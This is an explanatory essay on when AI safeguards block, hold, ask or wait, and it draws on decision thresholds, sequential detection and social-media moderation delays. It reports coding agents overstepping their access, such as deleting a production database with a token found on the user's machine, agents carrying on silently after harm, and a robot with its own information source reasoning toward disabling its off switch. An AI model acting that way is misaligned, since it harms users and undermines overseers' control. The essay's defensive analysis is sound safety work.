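# Reactive and Proactive Safeguards in AI Systems: When to Block, Wait, Observe or Ask

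## What safeguards can do, and at what moment

A safeguard on an AI system is any mechanism, inside the system or around it, that can limit what the system says or does, or what a user can do with it. Examples include a small program that reads each request before the model answers, a person who has to approve a payment, a rule that suspends an account, and a storage service that keeps deleted files for two days. Whoever runs a safeguard has to decide how and when it should respond to a possible harm. An early response can prevent the harm, but it is based on little evidence and will sometimes stop people who were doing nothing wrong. Waiting provides more evidence, but the response may come after the damage.

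A user asked a coding agent (an AI model that runs commands on a computer to carry out a task) to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a program. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives this example, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, adapted from a log of its own incidents.

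A safeguard could block that delete command, hold it for an hour or until a colleague has looked at it, or ask the user which branches they meant. It could also show a warning and let the command run, or log it for someone to read later. Another option is to let the deletion run but keep a copy so the user can undo it. Anthropic's safeguard blocks the command because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible.

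Similar wording causes problems in other studies too. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) examines innocent instructions that lead agents to do damage. In 31 of its wordings (35.6%), phrases such as "clean up" or "only the final version" led agents to delete or overwrite originals. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents hold back when they should. One of its instructions is "clean up my Gmail", which could mean archive, delete or unsubscribe. An agent fails if it picks one reading and acts on it without mentioning the others.

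Whether an action can be undone often depends on details that nobody considered beforehand. In April 2026 a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, along with its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send the command directly to the programming interface (API) of Railway, which hosted the database. Railway's dashboard held such deletions for 48 hours, but its API carried them out at once. The OECD entry lists significant data loss, but Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes for Railway that the company has since recovered all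 the data. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the API now waits 48 hours as well.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the cases of harm with a known recovery outcome, 40% were unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to reverse and 31% were easy. People seldom report a file they restored in a minute, so the true share of permanent losses is probably lower. Sometimes a service that nobody installed as an AI safeguard makes recovery possible. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the professor used Dropbox to recover a year of lecture notes that the agent had deleted. Some harms cannot be undone, such as someone reading a leaked password.

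### Five moments

The earliest a safeguard can act is when the request arrives. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* describes two ways to check it. In blocking mode, the main model waits for the result of the check. In parallel mode, the model starts at once, which saves time, but it may have done some work before the check rejects the request. OpenAI recommends blocking when the cost or risk of starting is too high.

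A safeguard can also act during the answer. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers, models set up to detect particular kinds of violation, running alongside the conversation. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt (the standing instructions that frame the model's replies) to steer what comes next. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic stops the reply altogether. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, customers whose data the company does not retain may receive an error partway through an answer.

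Safeguards for agents can also act just before an action executes, as in the branch deletion example. Claude Code sorts actions by how much damage they could do. It allows file reads without a check, and also edits inside the project folder, because the user can review and reverse those edits through version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to a classifier first. OpenAI's guide instead describes a pause for a person. The software records the pending action, saves its state, and resumes the same run once the person approves or rejects the action. Asking has its own weakness, since users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A check on the original request does not cover the actions that follow. In OpenAI's toolkit, request checks run only for the first agent in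 a chain, so the company advises developers to put a check next to the tool that performs the action.

After the task, a reviewer can read the log, compare the result with the request and undo what went wrong. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes in a holding area until the user commits them. In 8 of 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent itself found the damage and undid it. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but they were still in the holding area, where the user could reject them.

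Finally, a safeguard can act on the account, using evidence from many conversations. Some misuse is visible only when those conversations are examined together. For example, each message in an automated influence operation may look ordinary, so Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and searches the summaries for patterns.

### From a log entry to a call to the police

The table orders the available responses by how much they take from the person on the receiving end.

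| Response | What happens |
|---|---|
| Log | The request or action proceeds, and the safeguard keeps a record |
| Warn | The user sees a caution, or the model receives one with the material it is reading |
| Steer | Added instructions change the answer |
| Ask | Work pauses until the user clarifies or approves |
| Hold | The action waits for a fixed time or a review before it takes effect |
| Block | One request or action fails, and the rest continues |
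| Stop | The whole answer, task or session ends |
| Restrict | The user gets narrower answers, or loses access for a while |
| Ban | The user loses the account |
| Alert an outsider | The operator tells the police or another third party |

The order is approximate, because a 48-hour hold on an urgent payment can do more harm than a block that the user sees immediately and can work around. The table has no row for undo because undo repairs an action that has already happened, and an operator can combine it with any safeguard from a log entry to a ban.

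Operators also use these responses in sequence. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system hands the decision to a person. OpenAI restricts users in more than one way. It can suspend access to its cybersecurity models while it reviews suspicious activity, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes training its GPT-6 Astra model to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* also commits the company to notifying law enforcement when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

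### Before the effect or after it

A pre-emptive intervention acts before the request, post, answer or action takes effect. A deferred response lets it take effect or continue, and acts later on further evidence. The distinction depends on whether the action has taken effect, so a safeguard that acts late can still be pre-emptive. In YoloFS, the user reviews staged changes after the agent has finished, but the review is pre-emptive because the original files are still untouched. A ban is both, since it is a deferred response to the conduct that led to it and also pre-empts whatever the user would have done next.

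A safeguard therefore has to act by the point of no return, the last moment at which an intervention can still prevent the harm. Designers can move this point. Railway's delay moved it by two days, and Abdelwahab advises putting it "as far away from a single click as possible". Designers can also misjudge where it is. *MobileGrail* (2026), a paper on safeguards for agents that operate phones, compares two buttons in the Dropbox app. Tapping "Delete link" only opens a confirmation dialog, but tapping "Share" after the user has chosen a recipient shares the file immediately. A safeguard that waits for a confirmation step will be in time to stop the deletion but too late to stop the sharing.

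Deferral also requires somebody to notice the harm. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users had noticed, 83% of users spotted the harm immediately, 10% found out later and 8% remained unaware, typically because the agent had silently leaked credentials. Users could not rely on the agents to alert them, since in 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

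Content moderation has argued over the same choice for much longer. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann described moderation systems along four dimensions: human or automated, secret or transparent, centralised or distributed, and *ex ante* or *ex post*, meaning before or after the fact. Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, summarise his scheme and stress that the dimensions are independent, so a community can run automated, secret moderation at either moment. Review before publication catches harmful posts before anyone reads them, and may teach contributors to check themselves. It also costs moderators time and makes contributors wait, which can put newcomers off. Review afterwards keeps conversation fast and lets people see their work appear at once, but readers meet the bad posts first, if only briefly, and some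 posts escape notice altogether. Most systems that review beforehand also review afterwards. (On 17 Wikipedia editions, advance review kept low-quality edits out of sight with at most moderate effects on how much people contributed.)

Writers in this literature use "proactive" in different senses. Tran and colleagues use it for acting before publication, which matches "pre-emptive". Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) contrasts "proactive detection", in which the company finds a violation itself, with "reactive user reporting", in which it waits for a complaint. The company may still find the violation a week after the event, in which case the response is deferred even though the detection is proactive.

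*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding safeguard, which predicts a violation several steps ahead. In the paper's example, a household robot must not be out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes with the stove on. It starts cooking, then leaves to fetch a parcel. It hasn't broken the rule yet, but the risk grows with each minute. The monitor reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on. It counts how often each situation led to each other one in past runs, and uses those counts to calculate the probability that the current run will stay safe. It intervenes when that probability falls below a chosen threshold.

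In driving scenarios, this gave up to 15.84 seconds of warning at a threshold that raised no false alarms, and up to 38.66 seconds at stricter ones. In household tasks, prompting the agent to reconsider cut unsafe behaviour by 65%, but the agent completed only 80% of the tasks that an unmonitored agent completed. Wang and colleagues call a rule "reactive" if it fires only when a violation is imminent or has already happened. By that definition, Anthropic's block on the branch deletion is reactive, although most people would call it pre-emptive because it acts before the deletion happens.

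### False alarms when harm is rare

Every safeguard that has to tell harmful cases from harmless ones makes two kinds of mistake. It treats some harmless cases as harmful (false positives) and lets some harmful cases through (false negatives). Tuning a given filter to reduce one kind usually increases the other.

False positives matter more when the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful, is low. Suppose a service receives a million requests and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 100 harmful requests and 999,900 harmless ones. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged requests are harmful, which may surprise someone who has heard only that the filter is "95% accurate".

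In general, if *b* is the base rate, *t* the share of harmful cases caught and *f* the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged, the share of alarms that are true is

*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When *b* is tiny, a better catch rate hardly helps. A filter that caught all 100 harmful requests would still raise 9,999 false alarms. Cutting *f* from 1% to 0.01% would reduce the false alarms to about 100, so roughly half of all alarms would be true. A higher base rate has a similar effect. In a group where 1 in 100 users asks for something harmful, about half of the original filter's alarms would be true. This is one reason to use stronger responses on a group that earlier evidence has narrowed down.

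Anthropic's filter for Claude Code checks actions in two stages. The first check is fast and set to err towards blocking, and it wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by the company's staff. A slower check then reconsidered only the flagged actions and reduced that figure to 0.4%, but it also increased misses. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the first check alone missed 6.6% and the two together missed 17%, a rough estimate given so few cases. As an illustration, if the combined rates applied to the same million requests, the filter would raise 83 true alarms and about 4,000 false ones, so about 98% of its alarms would still be false.

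Whether false positives are tolerable depends on what the safeguard does when it raises an alarm. In Claude Code, a false positive usually leads to one retry, because the agent finds another way to do the job, but a person banned by mistake loses their account. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, a little over a tenth of the number of appeals. The true number of mistakes could be much higher, since some people who are wrongly banned never appeal.

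## Calculating whether to act now, wait or ask

If one request in 10,000 is harmful, only about 2% of the alarms from Claude Code's two-stage filter would be correct. Whether an operator should act on such an unreliable alarm depends on how much worse it is to miss a harmful request than to stop a harmless one.

### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability that a case is harmful, *H* the harm it does if nobody intervenes, and *C* the cost of intervening in a harmless case. Letting the case through costs *pH* on average, and intervening costs (1 − *p*)*C*. Intervening is cheaper when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

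*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a wrongful intervention (*H* = 100, *C* = 1), the break-even probability is 1/101, or about 1%. An alarm that is right 2% of the time is then worth acting on, even though 98 of every 100 people it stops have done nothing wrong. If a miss is only ten times as bad, the break-even probability rises to 9% and the same alarm no longer justifies acting. Each response has its own *C*, and so its own threshold. If a ban does 50 units of harm to an innocent user and *H* is still 100, the threshold is 33%.

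Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives this rule and applies it to card payments. A bank can be right to refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate. In his example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $50 payment if the probability of fraud is above 23%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%.

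Doctors reason in a similar way. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on a lung.

The rule needs a probability, but many classifiers produce only a score that ranks cases. *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that the threshold requires calibrated estimates, meaning that about 10% of the cases a classifier puts at 10% should turn out to be harmful. A classifier can lose its calibration when the base rate changes. Suppose a developer trains one on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and it gives a new request a 90% probability of harm. If only 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful in actual use, Elkan's correction for the base rate reduces the estimate to about 0.9%, just below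 break-even.

Operators with past cases can also test different thresholds on them and keep the one whose errors do the least total harm. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) did this for an edit filter and found that the best threshold was consistently higher than the one the formula gave. When a false alarm was counted as more than 30 times as bad as a miss, the best threshold was 100%, which made the filter useless.

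### Evidence that arrives message by message

A safeguard that monitors a conversation can wait for more evidence before it acts. The calculation is easier in odds, because each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds. The break-even odds are *C* to *H*, here 1 to 100.

Suppose the odds that a user is misusing the service start at 1 to 1,000. If 60% of a misuser's messages are suspicious, compared with 20% of anyone else's, each suspicious message triples the odds. They rise to 3 to 1,000 after the first, 9 to 1,000 after the second and 27 to 1,000 after the third. Break-even is 10 to 1,000, so the operator should intervene at the third suspicious message. An ordinary message halves the odds, since ordinary messages make up 40% of a misuser's messages and 80% of anyone else's.

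This assumes each message is independent evidence, which is often untrue. A novelist working on a crime story may send ten suspicious messages for one innocent reason, and the last few should hardly change the odds.

*Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) describes a rule for gathering cases until the evidence is strong enough to decide. To apply it to misuse detection, the operator first chooses two tolerable error rates: α, the share of harmless users the test may flag, and β, the share of misusers it may clear. The evidence ratio starts at 1, and each message multiplies it by the probability of that message coming from a misuser divided by the probability of it coming from a harmless user. The test flags the user if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, clears the user if it falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise continues.

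With α at 1% and β at 5%, those limits are 95 and about 1/20. Five suspicious messages in a row bring the ratio to 243, so the test flags the user. Five ordinary ones bring it to 1/32, so the test clears the user. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses the same procedure to pass or fail AI agents over repeated trials, where each trial costs money. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

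Wald's test assumes that a user is either a misuser or harmless from the start. But someone may chat harmlessly for a week and then turn to misuse, or a thief may take over the account. In a running total, the harmless week would count in the misuser's favour. E. S. Page's CUSUM (cumulative sum) procedure of 1954 removes that credit. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the steps:

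1. After each observation, add the logarithm of its evidence ratio to the total.
2. If the total is below zero, reset it to zero.
3. Raise the alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold.

In the example, a suspicious message adds 1.10 and an ordinary one subtracts 0.69. A threshold of 2.30 corresponds to a tenfold rise in the odds. If a user sends five ordinary messages and then three suspicious ones, a plain running total ends at −0.17 and raises no alarm. CUSUM stays at zero for the five ordinary messages, then rises to 1.10, 2.20 and 3.30, and raises the alarm at the third suspicious message.

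That threshold is too low for long conversations. Harmless users sometimes send three suspicious messages in a row, which would set off this alarm at least once every 155 messages on average. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays the true ones. Xie and colleagues show this with a stream of noisy measurements whose average moves from 0 to 0.1 after the 500th. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the change 60 measurements late. A threshold of 1 would detect it much sooner but produces a false alarm at the 112th measurement.

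When false alarms are rare, the average delay is roughly

log(*N*) / *D*,

where *N* is the average number of observations between false alarms and *D* is the average evidence in each observation after the change. A misuser's message in the example carries 0.38 on average. Allowing one false alarm per 1,000 messages gives a delay of about 18 messages, and allowing one per 10,000 gives about 24. So false alarms become ten times rarer for only six more messages of delay, which is a good bargain unless the harm happens during those six. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM's worst-case delay is close to the best possible when false alarms are very rare, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts.

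*SafeDream* (2026) describes a detector that runs CUSUM over conversations with an AI model. It converts each turn's risk score into log-odds, subtracts the average for harmless conversations and adds the result to a running total. When the total is in a grey zone below the alarm threshold, the system looks more closely before deciding. In the standard procedure, harmless observations tend to lower the total, but subtracting their exact average removes this tendency. In a long harmless conversation, chance alone could then carry the total to the threshold much sooner. Subtracting slightly more than the average would make the total tend to fall again.

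A filter that checks each message separately corresponds to an older method called the Shewhart chart. It makes no use of faint evidence that builds up slowly. But Xie and colleagues note that, for a given rate of false alarms, it has the best chance of detecting a change at the moment it happens. That makes it the better choice when a single message can do all the damage.

### When the third message is too late

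If the harm happens as soon as the model answers the second suspicious message, an alarm at the third is too late to prevent it.

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 misusers and a million harmless users, 360 misusers and 40,000 harmless users begin with two suspicious messages. Of those, 216 misusers and 8,000 harmless users then send a third. The table compares the operator's options for everyone who sent the first two, again with *H* = 100 and *C* = 1.

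| Policy | Cost to harmless users and of delay | Harm from misuse | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never intervene | 0 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| Block at the second message | 40,000 | 0 | 40,000 |
| Block at the third message | 8,000 | 36,000 | 44,000 |
| Hold at the second message and review | 6,036 | 7,200 | 13,236 |

Waiting for the third message before blocking is the worst policy, because it adds 8,000 wrongful blocks to harm that has already happened. Blocking at the second prevents all of that harm but is still worse than doing nothing, since odds of 9 to 1,000 are just below break-even. If the harm came only at a fourth message, blocking at the third would be worthwhile, because it would prevent 21,600 of harm and add 8,000 in wrongful blocks.

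A temporary hold gives the operator time to get more evidence before the harm can happen. In the last row, each hold and review is given a tenth of the weight of a wrongful block, and the reviewer is assumed to stop 80% of misusers and 5% of harmless users. Even with those mistakes, the total falls by almost two-thirds. The advantage would disappear if each hold had about two-thirds of the weight of a wrongful block, as it might when it delays an urgent payment.

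### Irreversible harm and irreversible interventions

A hold is useful because the operator can still choose either outcome afterwards. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) analysed the value of keeping a choice open when deciding whether to develop wild land. Development is irreversible, but preserved land can still be developed later, when people may know more about what it is worth. Arrow and Fisher showed that this chance to learn gives preservation an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value. The OECD lists three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

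The same reasoning applies to a permanent ban. Suppose there is a 30% probability that someone is misusing an account, and an investigation will settle the question tomorrow. Banning an innocent owner does 40 units of harm. Misuse does 100 if nobody stops it, including 5 on the first day. Waiting a day and then deciding does 1.5 units of harm on average (30% of 5), compared with 28 for banning now (70% of 40) and 30 for never banning (30% of 100). The break-even rule favours banning now because it compares only the last two options.

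If the whole 100 of harm would happen on the first day, waiting would cause 30 of harm on average, and the immediate ban would be better. A one-day suspension might be better still, because it would prevent that harm during the investigation. If a suspension did 2 of harm to an innocent owner, its average harm would be 1.4.

*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes the same two forces in climate policy. Money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered if the danger turns out to be small, which favours waiting, but damage to an ecosystem may be permanent, which favours acting early. Which force is stronger depends on the case. In Pindyck's basic model, none of the policy's cost can be recovered, and uncertainty raises the level of damage at which society should adopt it. With a discount rate of 4%, yearly volatility of 20% and no trend in the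 damage, that level is twice what it would be without uncertainty.

If a safeguard's intervention can't be undone, that is a reason to delay it, while irreversible harm is a reason to act early. When both are irreversible, the best option may be to make one of them reversible, as Railway did when it extended its 48-hour wait to deletions sent through its API. Delaying a decision helps only if someone will learn something in the meantime, so a hold that expires without review just postpones the same decision.

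### When a question is worth its cost

A safeguard can also get more evidence by asking someone. An early example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Horvitz explains in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* that LookOut did nothing when the probability was low, opened the calendar when it was high, and asked the user when it was in between. Questions are a kind of test, and *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that a medical test is useful only if its result is likely to affect what the doctor does.

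The value of a question can go into the same calculation. Let *k* be the cost of asking, *d* the share of harmful actions that the person stops and *e* the share of harmless ones that the person wrongly refuses. Asking is better than letting the action through when

*pHd* > (1 − *p*)*Ce* + *k*.

The left side is the harm that the person prevents. The right side is the cost of wrongful refusals plus the cost of the question. (A similar balance, between the runs an intervention rescues and the runs it spoils, applies to interrupting an agent during a task.) Asking is better than blocking outright when the value of the harmless actions that the person approves exceeds the harm the person lets through plus the cost of asking:

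(1 − *p*)*C*(1 − *e*) > *pH*(1 − *d*) + *k*.

With *H* = 100, *C* = 1 and *k* = 0.1, a person who never errs is worth asking when the probability of harm is between 0.1% and 90%. For someone who stops 80% of harmful actions and refuses 5% of harmless ones, the range narrows to about 0.2% to 4%. Above 4%, the operator should block the action without asking, because missing one harmful action in five would do too much harm.

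*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the same decision from the machine's side. A robot is designed to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. The action is worth *U* to the person, which may be negative, and switching off is worth zero.

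If the robot decides alone, the best it can expect is the larger of zero and the average of *U*. If it waits, a person who judges perfectly allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Waiting is therefore never worse than deciding alone, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks both good and bad outcomes are possible. If the robot is already certain about *U*, it has nothing to learn from the person, and any chance that the person will decide wrongly makes waiting worse.

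Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the problem of mistaken decisions with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler can't judge whether something is wrong, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch. For a robot whose uncertainty follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they calculate the gain from waiting as

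σ²*s* − |μ|*r*.

Here *s* measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the value of the action, and *r* is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is worthwhile when the robot is very uncertain and the person's decisions depend on the action's value, but not when the robot has good reason to be confident and the person overrules it more or less at random. Making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants would make it more likely to wait but also less useful.

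The paper's model of human error is generous because it assumes that people err mainly when little is at stake. Someone who has approved fifty requests in a row may approve the next without reading it, even if the stakes are high. Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts. If they approved harmful and harmless actions equally often, asking at the break-even probability would interrupt them without improving the expected outcome. We can't tell from the approval rate alone whether they do, since most of the actions may deserve approval.

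*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the bell curve and this model of human error typically unrealistic, and extends the result to any belief and any pattern of mistakes. The original game also assumes that asking has no downside and that the person is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another source might have reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

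### What the calculation leaves out

*H* is usually the hardest value to estimate. An operator may know roughly how many complaints and lost customers a wrongful block causes, but have little idea how much harm a dangerous answer would do. If *H* could plausibly be 10 to 1,000 times *C*, the break-even probability could be anywhere from 9% down to 0.1%. Medicine has a similar problem, and *Support of personalized medicine through risk-stratified treatment recommendations* reports a proposal to use two thresholds. Doctors would recommend treatment above the upper threshold, advise against it below the lower one, and take the patient's preferences into account in between. An operator could likewise block requests above 9%, allow those below 0.1%, and hold the rest or ask questions about them.

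The formula also adds together losses to different people. In Elkan's example, the bank bears the losses from both kinds of error, because it pays for fraud and loses annoyed customers. With an AI system, a wrongful block may harm the user, while a miss harms a stranger. An operator that counts only its own losses will underestimate whichever harm leads to fewer complaints. Even a fair total doesn't show how the harm is distributed. If the false positives fall mostly on security researchers, whose ordinary work resembles misuse, the average harm per user may look small even though a few people can hardly use the service.

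Finally, the probabilities come from past behaviour, and misusers can change their behaviour in response to the safeguard. Suppose the share of suspicious messages falls from 60% to 30% among misusers and stays at 20% among other users. Even if the operator measures the new rates correctly and still allows one false alarm per 10,000 messages, the average delay grows from about 24 messages to more than 300.

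## How much harm a delay lets through: evidence from social media

How much harm a late response can prevent depends on how much has already happened. Social media offers unusually good evidence on this because platforms have spent years deleting published posts, and researchers can count the shares and replies a post collected before its deletion.

### Posts that lead to more posts

A harmful post does part of its damage by prompting other people to post something similar. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, treat this like the spread of an infection. Each harmful post leads directly to an average of n∗ more, and each of those leads to n∗ more. If n∗ is below 1, the chain dies out after an average of 1/(1 − n∗) posts, including the original, which is five posts when n∗ is 0.8.

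Now suppose moderators delete every harmful post once it has been up for a time Δ. By then it has produced only nΔ direct offspring, so the total falls to 1/(1 − nΔ). The share of harm avoided is

(n∗ − nΔ) / (1 − nΔ).

How quickly nΔ approaches n∗ depends on the half-life, the time a post takes to produce half of its direct offspring. Schneider and Rizoiu cite half-lives of 24 minutes on Twitter, 105 minutes on Facebook, 20 hours on Instagram and 8.8 days on YouTube. A one-day delay therefore covers 60 half-lives on Twitter but only about a ninth of one on YouTube.

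Late deletion can still be useful when posts are contagious. Suppose 90% of a post's direct offspring appear before moderators delete it. If n∗ is 0.8, nΔ is 0.72 and deletion avoids 29% of the harm. If n∗ is 0.4, nΔ is 0.36 and deletion avoids only 6%. Moderators prevent a tenth of the direct offspring in both cases, but on the more contagious topic each of those posts would have started a longer chain. (The formula counts the original post as harm, although deleting it later can't prevent it. Counting only the offspring, deletion avoids 36% and 16%.)

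Schneider and Rizoiu fitted their model to tweets from the second half of 2022, of which 479,051 had the hashtag #climatescam, popular with climate-change deniers, and 278,899 had #americafirst or #americansfirst. For #climatescam, the median n∗ was 0.75 and the median half-life was about 7 minutes. Deleting tweets after 24 hours would avoid 29% of the harm. For #americafirst, the medians were 0.44 and 14 minutes, and deletion after 24 hours would avoid 13%. To avoid 20% of the harm, moderators would have to act within 2.2 hours on #americafirst but could take more than a day on #climatescam.

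Deleting a post after a day still helps, even though half of the responses arrive within minutes, because interest in a post fades quickly at first and then very slowly. On the fitted curve, about 14% of a #climatescam post's direct offspring appear after the first day. If interest kept halving every 7 minutes, practically none would, and deleting the post after a day would achieve nothing. An operator therefore can't judge from the half-life alone whether it is too late to act.

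### When moderators miss the copies

The formula assumes that moderators find every harmful descendant of a post and delete each after the same delay. This is hard because people rephrase what they repeat or post a screenshot of it. The table shows what happens if moderators find fewer descendants in the first example, where n∗ is 0.8 and moderators delete each post after 90% of its direct offspring have appeared.

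| What moderators delete | Harmful posts in total | Harm avoided |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 5.0 | 0% |
| Only the original | 4.6 | 8% |
| The original and half of its descendants | 4.0 | 20% |
| The original and all its descendants | 3.6 | 29% |

Much of the benefit of late deletion comes from finding and deleting the descendants as well. If moderators deleted only the original post, the harm avoided would be n∗ − nΔ. For the two hashtags, the 24-hour figures would drop from 29% to 10% and from 13% to 9%, and the more contagious topic would lose nearly all of its advantage over the other.

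Schneider and Rizoiu advise flaggers to concentrate on posts with n∗ above 0.8, where they think deletion can avoid more than half of the harm. In an article for general readers, they explain that flaggers could estimate n∗ for a new post from earlier discussions. Prioritizing posts by n∗ would make good use of flaggers' time if all harmful posts were equally bad, but it would put a death threat that nobody repeats at the back of the queue, because its n∗ is near zero.

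### How long platforms take

Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, estimated how much engagement (likes, shares and comments) Facebook prevented by removing posts. They followed 2.6 million public posts in English, Ukrainian and Russian for about six weeks in the summer of 2023, and checked every few hours which ones had disappeared. Half of a post's engagement typically arrived within three hours, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025). The team built a model to predict how much engagement each removed post would have collected, and found that removal had prevented only 24–30% of it. Laura Edelson, who led the work, blames Facebook's combination of "a fast feed algorithm and slow content moderation."

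Most of the removed posts were spam, so we can learn little from the estimate about threats or abuse. The estimate probably also leaves out the posts Facebook caught fastest, because a post that the company blocked at upload or deleted before the first check would not be in the data.

Illegal content can stay up for much longer. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms send records of their moderation decisions to a public database. In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) estimated the average time from posting to removal, using the 2024 records in which five platforms gave illegality as the reason.

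| Platform | Records | Average delay |
|---|---:|---:|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days |

These averages hide large differences between kinds of content. Copyright violations make up 92% of YouTube's records, and its average for hate speech was 12 days.

Truong and colleagues then simulated a network of about 10,000 accounts, using follower links from Twitter. At each step, an account posts something new, reshares something from its feed or does nothing. About one new message in 100 is illegal. Each illegal message has the same chance of removal at every step, and removal deletes it from all feeds. The researchers varied that chance and compared the results with runs without any removals.

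When removal took less than nine hours on average, it cut the amount of illegal content in circulation, the number of people who saw it and the number of views by roughly 95–100%. When it took an average of one day, the number of people reached and the number of views fell by only about 60%. Beyond an average of 46 days, removal no longer noticeably reduced the amount in circulation. By these estimates, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube all take longer than that.

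These results look much worse than Schneider and Rizoiu's, mainly because the delays are much longer. With a one-day delay, though, removal cuts views by 60% in the simulation, compared with 13% and 29% of harm avoided in the Twitter model. Part of the gap arises because Schneider and Rizoiu count new posts rather than views. The simulation also deletes every reshared copy at once, whereas in the Twitter model each descendant stays up for its own 24 hours. And because removal times in the simulation vary around the average, half of the illegal messages are removed within 17 hours.

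At long delays, the Twitter model becomes the more optimistic one. Its curve implies that deleting a #climatescam post after 46 days would still avoid about 14% of the harm. That estimate is probably too high, because it depends on the few replies that arrive weeks after the post and on moderators finding all of them.

The database has weaknesses too. Platforms fill it in themselves, and they attribute more than 99% of their decisions to breaches of their own terms of service rather than to illegality, so the records that Truong and colleagues used may not be typical. The researchers left out X (formerly Twitter) because its data looked suspicious. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) found that X had reported a delay of zero for every decision it submitted. The averages may also be too low, because the curve that Truong and colleagues fitted gives little weight to posts that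 stayed up for a very long time.

### What a deadline does to decisions

A legal deadline is one way to make platforms act faster. Germany and Austria used to give them 24 hours to take down plainly illegal posts and a week for less obvious ones. The DSA has no fixed deadline, although Schneider and Rizoiu describe its limit as 24 hours too. As Truong and colleagues point out, the Act requires platforms to remove illegal content "expeditiously" and to handle notices "in a timely manner".

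This kind of deadline runs from when somebody notifies the platform. Most platforms already report a median response within 24 hours of a notice, so much of the delay in the database probably comes before anyone flags the post. A tighter deadline would not shorten that part of the delay. Truong and colleagues want platforms to record when they detected a post or received a notice, as well as when they removed it, so that outsiders can tell slow detection from slow decisions.

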